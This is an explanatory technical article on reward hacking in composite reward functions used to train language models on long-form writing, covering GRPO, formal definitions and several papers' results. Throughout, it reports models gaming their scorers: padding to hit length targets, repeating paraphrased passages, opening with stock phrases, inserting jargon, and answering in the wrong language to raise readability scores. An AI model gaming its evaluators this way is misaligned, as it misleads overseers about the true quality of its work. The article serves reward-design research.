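# Reward hacking in composite reward functions for open-ended text generation

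## What is a composite reward, and when has a model hacked it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A composite reward combines several separate measures of an answer, called terms, into one number. These terms might include format, length, factual accuracy and general quality. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward, but the quality that the designers wanted it to represent stays the same or falls.

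Rewards for mathematics can be much simpler. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of the work, describes a second reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between the right tags, so even this reward had two terms. But the accuracy term covered most of what mattered and took little compute.

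Thousands of different essays could answer the same prompt well, and no answer key lists them all. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write pieces of several thousand words. They call comparison with a correct answer generally infeasible for open-ended text, because its quality is partly subjective and has many dimensions. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out that there is also no consistent and precise method for checking the facts in a long answer.

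Designers can measure some aspects of an essay. A program can count words, a search engine can find evidence about a date, and a model trained on people's choices can predict which of two drafts they would prefer. None of these measures the essay's overall quality, so a composite reward combines them in the hope that together they come close enough.

### The four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule check, a short program that involves no judgement, such as Wu and colleagues' length term. A separate language model estimates a suitable word range for each prompt, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer inside the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word answer scores 0.5. Rule checks are usually accurate, but they measure very little.

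A reward model is a language model that outputs a single score for an answer. It is trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and training pushes the scores apart until they predict those marks. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model that Wu and colleagues built for writing is supposed to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness in one score, which comes with no explanation.

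An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted, without special training, to grade an answer or compare two. Chen and colleagues have the judge compare each new answer with one from the model they started from, and the reward term is 1 if the new answer wins and 0 otherwise. A judge can also grade answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria usually written for one prompt. The weakness is that the reward inherits the judging model's preferences and blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

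A reward can also come from a verifier, which is any program or model that decides during training whether an answer meets a stated requirement. To judge factual accuracy, the verifier needs evidence, which the system can retrieve. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the system fetches the documents most similar to the prompt and answer, and a language model looks for contradictions between them and the answer. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. Other systems split the answer into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and look up each one, which is slow. Chen and colleagues started from a method that took about two minutes per answer and had to get it under five seconds before they could use it in training.

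### From several scores to one number

Designers usually combine the terms by weighted addition, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe as common practice:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $n$ is the number of terms, $r_i(x,y)$ is the score term $i$ gives the answer, and $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives that term. The standard training algorithm receives only the sum $R$, without information about how much each term contributed.

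A real case has more parts than one might expect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, work at the Chinese company Baidu on long factual answers, and their reward is

$$R = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_g + R_l + R_f$$

The first two terms use a checklist of verified facts prepared for each prompt. $R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly, and $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the share stated correctly among only the listed facts that the answer addresses. $R_{\text{truth}}$ averages a small model's estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. The weights $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ add up to 1. $R_g$ comes from a reward model for general quality and has a weight of 0.1, although general quality is arguably what readers care about most. $R_l$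 is a length penalty, and $R_f$ is a format rule.

### One training step

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Wu, Chen, Li and their colleagues all applied it to long text.

A step begins with one prompt and a group of $G$ answers, all of which the current policy samples. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The scorers grade every answer, and the weighted sum gives each a reward, $R_1$ to $R_G$. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far it lies above or below the average of its group, in units of the group's spread:

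$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose four essays receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the wording of the last two essays more likely and the wording of the first two less likely.

Two features of this arithmetic matter for reward hacking. First, only score differences within the group count. If all four essays have perfect format, the format term adds the same amount to each and cancels out, whatever its weight. Training reinforces whatever made one essay score higher than the others, whether or not it made the essay better. Second, in the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so padding in the highest-scoring essay is reinforced as much as its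 best sentence.

Chen and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division inflates the advantages on prompts where the answers score almost the same. Without it, however, prompts on which only a few answers succeed count for less, and those may be the instructive ones.

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm changes the policy so as to increase the average, over all tokens, of

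$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Clipping this ratio limits how far one batch of essays can move the model. *LongWriter-Zero* sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so a token from a good answer gets no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

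The last part is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities of the policy, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model that training started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this change. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 with a new reference model every 400 steps, and Wu and colleagues set it to zero. At zero, the objective no longer penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so preserving good writing depends entirely on the composite reward. The next step then begins with new answers from the updated policy.

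### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what training optimises. Reward hacking is the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

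$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes things worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward is lower. Their rule of thumb is that a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Most composite rewards for essays would have trouble passing this test, because they include a format rule but often omit originality,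 argument and tone.

If a policy can vary its probabilities continuously, as a language model can, two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Skalse and colleagues proved this for simplified settings with finitely many states. Their definition of hackability is also very strict, because one such pair is enough to make the rewards hackable, even if training never comes near it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking."

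Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition too restrictive to be useful and define hacking relative to a base policy instead. For a language model, this would be the model before reinforcement learning. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Length fits this definition well, because longer answers may really be better among ordinary answers, and the correlation breaks down only when training optimises for length.

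Both definitions require a true reward, which nobody has for essays, so experimenters substitute a measurement that was not used in training. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines the amount of hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of the training judge and its criteria. This definition is looser than Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, because the gap can grow even when quality only stops improving. It is also only as reliable as the independent signal, which is very often another language model.

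### The score that keeps rising

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of such a gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policies trained, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell.

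For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. In their runs $\alpha$ could stay the same for every size of proxy while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model bought a later and higher peak. It did not abolish the peak. More training data for the proxy helped as well. A larger policy, 6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion, started out better but over-optimised by about the same amount.

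Gao and colleagues suspect that the downturn comes from answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later argued in theory that a penalty can protect the true reward, though they prefer a different measure of distance.

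These experiments are old and used GPT-3-era models, one learned reward, and an algorithm that preceded GRPO. The same pattern has since appeared in the training of a much larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* shows the score from its helpfulness reward model rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, after finding that more steps could lead to hacking. Contest programming is very different from essay writing, but the decline in performance can be measured objectively.

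### A scorer that misjudges, and a reward that leaves something out

Gao and colleagues' set-up can detect only one problem, a proxy that disagrees with its labels. They note that over-optimisation can also arise when the labels do not match what people actually want, which their set-up cannot detect. The same distinction applies to composite rewards. A scorer can misjudge the answer, or the reward can be incomplete even though every scorer is right.

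In an invented example, the prompt is "Explain in about 400 words why leaves change colour in autumn." The reward has a length rule and a term for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose an essay claims that frost turns leaves red. The verifier retrieves a page that mentions frost and red leaves in the same paragraph, and marks the claim as supported. But according to the page, a hard frost spoils the red. The verifier has misjudged, since a careful reader with the same page and instructions would have rejected the claim. A policy rewarded for such claims will drift towards confident statements that contain the right keywords.

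Now suppose another essay states that leaves contain chlorophyll, that oaks can live for centuries, that maple sap makes syrup, and so on for 400 words. The verifier correctly marks every claim as supported, and the length is right, so the essay gets full marks without explaining why leaves change colour. Every scorer has worked correctly, but the reward is incomplete because it has no term for answering the question.

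The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A stronger verifier would catch the frost claim, but it would still give the second essay full marks. Only changing what the reward measures could help with the second essay.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) test for misjudgements and omissions separately, using medical and science questions. To find misjudgements, they give the same answers and criteria to the training verifier and three stronger models, then count the criteria that the verifier credits and all three stronger models reject. To find omissions, they compare strong judges that have the criteria with strong judges that do not. If the judges with the criteria prefer the trained model's answers and those without them prefer the original model's, the criteria have missed something.

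*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) observes that even a reward for the correct final answer is underspecified, because the designer also wants sound reasoning and the answer key covers only the result. Some cases are hard to classify. If a reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone because the people who labelled its data liked one, it has predicted their choices accurately. Whether it has misjudged the text depends on what the designer claimed the term would measure, and this is hard to settle if the claim was as vague as "general quality".

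## How is a composite reward for long-form writing built?

LongWriter-Zero is a useful example because Wu and colleagues published almost every part of its reward and listed how the model exploited it. They trained the model to write pieces of several thousand words, starting from the open model Qwen2.5-32B and continuing its pretraining on 30 billion tokens of text, mostly books. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO on requests that people had typed into chatbots, keeping only those that called for long, careful writing. The model plans in a separate block of reasoning before it writes. The reward has three terms, which score the result's length, writing quality and format.

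### The length term

Wu and colleagues use QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to predict the word range for each prompt. If the user names a number, the range is that number plus or minus 10 percent. "At least 2,000 words" becomes 2,000 to 2,200, which adds an upper limit the user didn't ask for. Otherwise the model bases the range on the kind of text, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high school essay or 6,000 to 10,000 for an academic paper. A question about how to start a thesis gets 400 to 800 words, because the user wants advice, not a thesis.

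For an answer of $L$ words and a predicted range from $L_{\text{lower}}$ to $L_{\text{upper}}$, the term is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{L}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } L < L_{\text{lower}} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le L \le L_{\text{upper}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{L_{\text{max}} - L}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } L > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

For a request of 3,000 words, the target range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. A 3,000-word answer scores 1, and a 1,500-word answer scores 1,500/2,700, or about 0.56. Adding 100 words to the shorter answer would raise its score by about 0.04, regardless of their content.

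Wu and colleagues do not give a value for $L_{\text{max}}$, the length at which an overlong answer's score drops to zero. If it were 12,000 words, the highest upper limit the predictor may return, an answer 700 words over the range would score 0.92 and one 700 words under it would score 0.74. The reward would then penalize writing too much far less than writing too little.

Other designs use simpler or more forgiving length rules. *LARFT* (2026) scores an answer as 1 minus its relative distance from the target length, with a minimum of 0. If the target is 3,000 words, only an answer of exactly that length earns full marks, and one of 1,500 words earns 0.5. *ACE-RL* (2025) allows a 20 percent deviation.

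An experiment with much shorter answers shows what can happen without a length term. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different scorers. One copy was trained with a general reward model, and within 60 steps it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The other was trained with PrefBERT, a small model they had built to rate an answer against a reference answer. The first copy's answers averaged 710 words and the second's 258. GPT-4, as judge, rated the two almost equally, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. But human readers, who did not know which model had written what, gave the first copy 2.55, lower than the 3.21 they gave the model from before training, and gave the second 3.36. The readers were four of the paper's authors, which weakens the result somewhat,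 but the gap is large.

In one example, the prompt asked for 66 words on a petition to save *The Exorcist*. The general reward model gave 0.37 to a 688-word answer that misunderstood the request and 0.22 to a sensible 58-word answer. PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82, respectively, but it can only be used where a reference answer exists.

Padding is harder to tell from useful detail when nobody reads the answers. In *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write short how-to instructions, removing the length term raised one model's output from 97 to 149 tokens per answer and its benchmark score from 48.6 to 67.0. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity and keeps the length term. That may well be right, but some of the extra 52 tokens could have been steps a reader needed.

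Some scorers favour short answers instead. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, using an LLM judge that deducts points for faults such as clichés and clumsy dialogue. Shorter stories scored too high because they had fewer sentences that could contain faults. To correct this, they multiply the reward by the square root of actual length over requested length, with a floor of 0.15, in addition to penalising stories that miss the target length. This multiplier leaves a half-length story with about 71 percent of its reward. They chose a gentle curve because a dominant length penalty had often destabilised training. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that long narratives came out too short and short pieces too wordy, and uses a separate length rule for each.

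### Quality, format and repetition

Wu and colleagues built their writing reward model on Qwen2.5-72B, which makes it more than twice the size of the policy. They state that it does not try to cover detailed factual accuracy. The other two terms don't cover it either, so no part of the reward checks details such as whether a date in an essay is right.

The format term checks that the output consists of exactly one block of reasoning followed by one block with the finished text, and it penalises passages that overlap in meaning. The designers added this penalty because they foresaw that a model could exploit the length term, easily reaching 3,000 words by writing nearly the same paragraph several times.

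They do not add up the three raw scores. They normalise each term within the group of answers, so that a term with a larger numerical scale cannot drown out the others, and then average the three advantages:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

This gives the word count the same weight as everything the writing model measures.

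### The results and their judges

| Model | WritingBench (1–10) | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1447 |
| without the extra pretraining | 8.12 | 1221 |
| without the extra pretraining or the reasoning block | 8.04 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on example texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 1343 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |

WritingBench has 1,200 prompts, and its judge is a 7-billion-parameter critic model that agrees with people 83 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues warn that such a small critic may be fooled by tricks of wording and sentence structure. Their own benchmark, Arena-Write, has 100 prompts. It compares a model's answers with those of six other models and computes an Elo rating from the wins and losses. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the base for their writing reward model. If the judge and the reward model both overrate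 some style, the policy could have learned that style in training and then won comparisons with it.

Two further comparisons used about 200 real requests. GPT-4.1 preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six rivals, with win rates from just over 62 percent to 98.2 percent. Three people with undergraduate degrees compared it with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did, which lowered the win rate a little, but still preferred LongWriter-Zero. The human comparison is the best evidence in the paper because no language model did the judging, though the text omits the human win rates.

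The ablations show that the reasoning block and the extra pretraining both helped. No ablation removes a term from the reward, so they cannot show how much the length or format term contributed.

LongWriter-Zero did less well in later tests by other groups. Rajendhran and colleagues compared 14 models and a set of human-written stories on 45 story prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and LongWriter-Zero came last. On a second creative-writing benchmark it came 13th of 14. Most of the other models were newer, but a DeepSeek model from early 2025, less than half its size, beat it both times. LongWriter-Zero may just be weak at fiction, since literature and art was also its lowest-scoring domain in the original WritingBench results. On WritingBench, *ACE-RL* reports a score of 80.30 out of 100 for LongWriter-Zero, whereas *R2-Write* (2026) reports 76.56, below a 7-billion-parameter model at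 78.20.

### Three exploits

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, lists two ways the policy exploited the reward, and the revised version adds a third.

The policy sometimes began pieces with stock phrases such as "Early morning..." because the writing reward model reliably gave them high scores. Wu and colleagues say these openings made a text seem more coherent without adding substance to the story.

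In the second exploit, the policy reached the length target by repeating passages it had already written, with slight changes. The length term counted the words correctly. The repetition check was meant to prevent this exploit but failed, because its penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences caught exact copies more easily than paraphrases.

The third is impressive vocabulary, which the writing reward model misjudged as it had the openings. In the first version, Wu and colleagues give "quantum entanglement", "neural manifold" and "complex systems" as examples of terms that the model overvalued. The policy inserted such terms even where they made no sense, and the text looked more expert than it was.

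GRPO probably makes such habits more persistent. Once every essay in a group opens with the same stock phrase, the phrase no longer gives any essay an advantage, but nothing discourages it because this training had no KL penalty.

In response, Wu and colleagues strengthened the structural checks on format and added a multi-stage detector for repeated wording and patterns. They say these changes substantially reduced the most common exploits but did not eliminate them. They report no rates from before or after the changes, so it is unclear how common the keyword habit was or how much the exploits declined. They also do not report any correction to the writing reward model, which was the source of both the openings and the vocabulary. They suggest that future work use reward models that account for facts and the structure of a whole text, along with regular human audits.

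A sample chosen for display shows a different weakness. The prompt asked for a 400-word ghost story "with clear logic". The narrator remembers their mother humming lullabies at the rocking chair, but a paragraph later we learn that she died giving birth to the narrator. This contradiction might be acceptable in a ghost story, but the only reward term that could have penalized it is the writing model, which combines coherence with everything else in a single score.

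### Three other choices of terms

The reward most similar to LongWriter-Zero's comes from Tencent's *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026). It also uses a writing reward model, which was trained on 200,000 labelled examples. A second term covers the prompt's explicit requirements. Qwen2.5-72B turns these into a checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. One example prompt asks for a slogan of at most 15 words that begins with X. The writing reward model gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke these rules and 8.9 to one that followed them, so the wrong slogan would have won on quality alone.

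Instead of giving the check a fixed weight, they subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every answer that fails, large enough to push all of them below the group's average:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\text{max}}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number that break a rule, $r_{\text{max}}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest score among the rule-breaking answers, and $\gamma$ is a safety margin. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and the margin is 1. The penalty is then (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The second answer drops to 4 and the average becomes 5, so only the first answer gets reinforced.

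With the writing model as the only reward, answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and the trained model followed instructions less well than before training. With both terms in fixed proportions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 7.13 on WritingBench, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The penalty raised this to 7.34. Reaching the headline figure of 7.93 also required discarding groups of answers that offer little to learn from, so the penalty accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain. The reward still has no term for factual accuracy or repetition, and it constrains length only where the prompt does. The check treats an answer that misses one of six demands the same as one that misses all six.

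Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, do without a reward model during training. Their work at Huawei covers general instructions more than long essays. They start from reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini and split the reward into content and style. For style, a language model writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. For content, it extracts the key points of each reference answer and a few short keywords for each point. The content score compares the sequence of keywords in the new answer, $K_y$, with the sequence in the reference, $K_z$, and averages this ratio over the key points:

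$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z \text{ and } K_y}{\max(|K_z|,\ |K_y|)}$$

The denominator penalizes padding. Suppose the reference on autumn leaves has the keywords "chlorophyll", "sunlight" and "pigments". An answer that uses them once, in that order, scores 3/3. An answer that uses that sequence three times has nine keywords, but only three match, so it scores 3/9.

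Jiang and colleagues tested what happens without this protection by rewarding answers simply for the share of keywords they contained. The policy wrote very long answers to include them all, and its average over five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, no better than the 18.1 it scored with no content term. Even the protected version does not check what an answer says about its keywords, so "Chlorophyll blocks sunlight and destroys pigments" would get full marks. A good essay that made different points from the references would score badly.

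In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model on Chinese medical questions, using a reward with four terms. The first checks that the required tags are present. The second, ROUGE-L, measures how many characters the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The third uses a ranking model to score how close the two answers are in meaning. For the fourth, an LLM judge grades the answer's logic, medical knowledge and weighing of alternative diagnoses. The paper does not state how the four terms are weighted.

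That judge receives only the model's reasoning, not the advice the patient would read. The advice affects the reward only through its similarity to the reference, and "take this with alcohol" has nearly the same characters as "do not take this with alcohol". Zeng and colleagues also wrote a second set of judging instructions that covers the answer's factual accuracy and clinical safety, but they list it for evaluation, not as part of the reward.

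Their results also show that such terms can move in opposite directions. In one variant, they trained only on answers that scored above their group's average. On one of the two test sets, this variant's judge score was higher than ordinary GRPO's (0.783 versus 0.649), but its answers were less close in meaning to the reference (0.688 versus 0.783).

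## What happens when the terms are combined into one number?

Suppose two essays answer the prompt about autumn leaves, and the reward adds a length score to factual precision with equal weights. The short essay has 252 words against a lower limit of 360, so it scores 0.7 for length. The verifier finds support for nine of its ten claims, which adds 0.9 for a total of 1.6. The padded essay has 400 words and scores 1 for length, but only 13 of its 20 claims have support, which adds 0.65 for a total of 1.65. Training therefore favors the padded essay despite its lower factual precision.

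In a sum, a high score on one term makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. It does the most harm when one term is much easier to raise than the other. For example, a model can learn to add 150 words long before it learns to get more facts right. Weights only change how much of one term is needed to offset a loss in another. If precision counts double, the short essay wins by 2.5 to 2.3, but a gain of 0.3 points in length still offsets a loss of 0.15 points in precision.

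*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training models to describe images, proves that when GRPO receives only total scores, every combination of scores with the same total gives an answer the same advantage, provided the other answers in the group are fixed. This is because GRPO calculates the advantage using only the answer's total and the mean and spread of the group's totals.

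### The term with the widest spread

Even if a designer gives two terms equal weights, they may have very unequal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each term correlates with the advantage under GRPO. If the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the result is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of term $i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The narrow term hardly affects training, however important it is. In open-ended writing, the quality score may well be the narrow one, since judges' scores for answers to the same prompt often cluster, as *RankBuffer* (2026) points out.

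Ichihara and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward combined a term that compared the translation with a reference and a term that measured readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model learned to answer in English instead, which avoided difficult Japanese words entirely, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent after.

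MO-GRPO, the proposed remedy for the terms' unequal spreads, computes a separate advantage for each term and then adds the advantages. LongWriter-Zero's averaging follows the same idea. With MO-GRPO, 5.6 percent of the outputs were not in Chinese. Repairing the readability term by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language worked almost as well. With that penalty, ordinary GRPO produced 1.2 percent of its outputs in a language other than Chinese, and its win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74.0 percent. Most of the damage came from the readability scorer, which gave high scores to English text when the output should have been in Japanese or Chinese, and the unequal spreads made it worse.

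Ichihara and colleagues also tested short answers to general instructions. One term was the score from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other was closeness to a reference answer's length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score on the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 on the reward model and 0.44 on length. They consider this the right outcome when terms conflict, but it also means that the model learned almost nothing.

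### Normalising each term first

The best-known version of this remedy is NVIDIA's GDPO. Liu and colleagues explain the problem using a minimal example with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1.

Suppose one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, so their totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, dividing by one less than the number of answers, as in the examples below. GRPO subtracts the mean from each total and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer passes both checks instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The difference between the totals has doubled, but so has the standard deviation, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71.

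GDPO normalises each reward before adding them. When the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 to the worse answer and +0.71 to the better one, so the sums are −1.41 and +1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, so the sums are −0.71 and +0.71.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
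| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

Under GDPO, passing two checks counts for more than passing one. However, another example in the GDPO paper doesn't work. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Contrary to the paper's claim, GDPO does too if the rewards have equal weights, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

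The sum of the normalised scores grows as designers add terms, so GDPO rescales it over the whole training batch, which contains the answers to many prompts:

$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is an answer's summed advantage and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the batch mean is also zero and the step only divides each $A_i$ by the same number. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

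Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and programming. In the tool-call test, a small Qwen model had to choose the right function and format its output correctly. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correctly formatted outputs with GDPO, compared with 30.2 percent and 76.3 percent with GRPO.

In mathematics, a correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. On AIME, a hard competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 29.4 percent accuracy with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. The model had scored 29.8 percent before this training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy while making its answers much shorter. With larger models, GRPO was slightly ahead on several of the easier tests. In programming with three rewards, the two methods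 solved about the same number of problems, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

A method can also tell two combinations of scores apart without ranking them well. In one group from Ye and colleagues' illustration, two captions score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two terms. GRPO gives a third caption an advantage of 1.12 whether it scores (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9). Separate normalisation gives it 0.28 and 0.22 respectively, before the batch step. The difference comes from the spread of scores in the group, not from which term readers care about. GDPO also still adds the terms at the end, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

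### A term that almost every answer passes

Normalising each term separately can give a minor term too much influence. Suppose 15 of 16 essays pass a format check scored 1 or 0. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each passing essay gets +0.25 and the failing one gets −3.75. If the failing essay is the best written, at two standard deviations above the group's average for quality, its total is still −1.75, while an essay of average quality that passes the check gets +0.25.

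This may be acceptable if a missing tag makes the output unusable. It is harder to defend if the check is unreliable, because a verifier that wrongly fails one essay out of 16 produces the same −3.75. Conversely, a lone essay that meets a hard requirement gets +3.75, which can help the policy learn to meet that requirement. GDPO applies weights after the normalisation, so a designer can lower the weight of the format term, but the right weight depends on how many essays pass, which changes during training.

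Ordinary GRPO has a related weakness. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a reward for questions with short answers. Each response scores +1 if it agrees with the majority answer and −1 if it doesn't, and a small extra term $b_i$ with weight $\lambda = 0.1$ applies only to responses that agree. The extra term is too small to lift a disagreeing response above an agreeing one. But if every response agrees, only the extra term varies, and the advantage becomes

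$$A_i = \frac{\lambda b_i - \lambda \bar{b}}{\lambda s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average of the extra term and $s_b$ is its standard deviation. The weight cancels. A term that the designer meant as a minor nudge now determines the entire update for that prompt.

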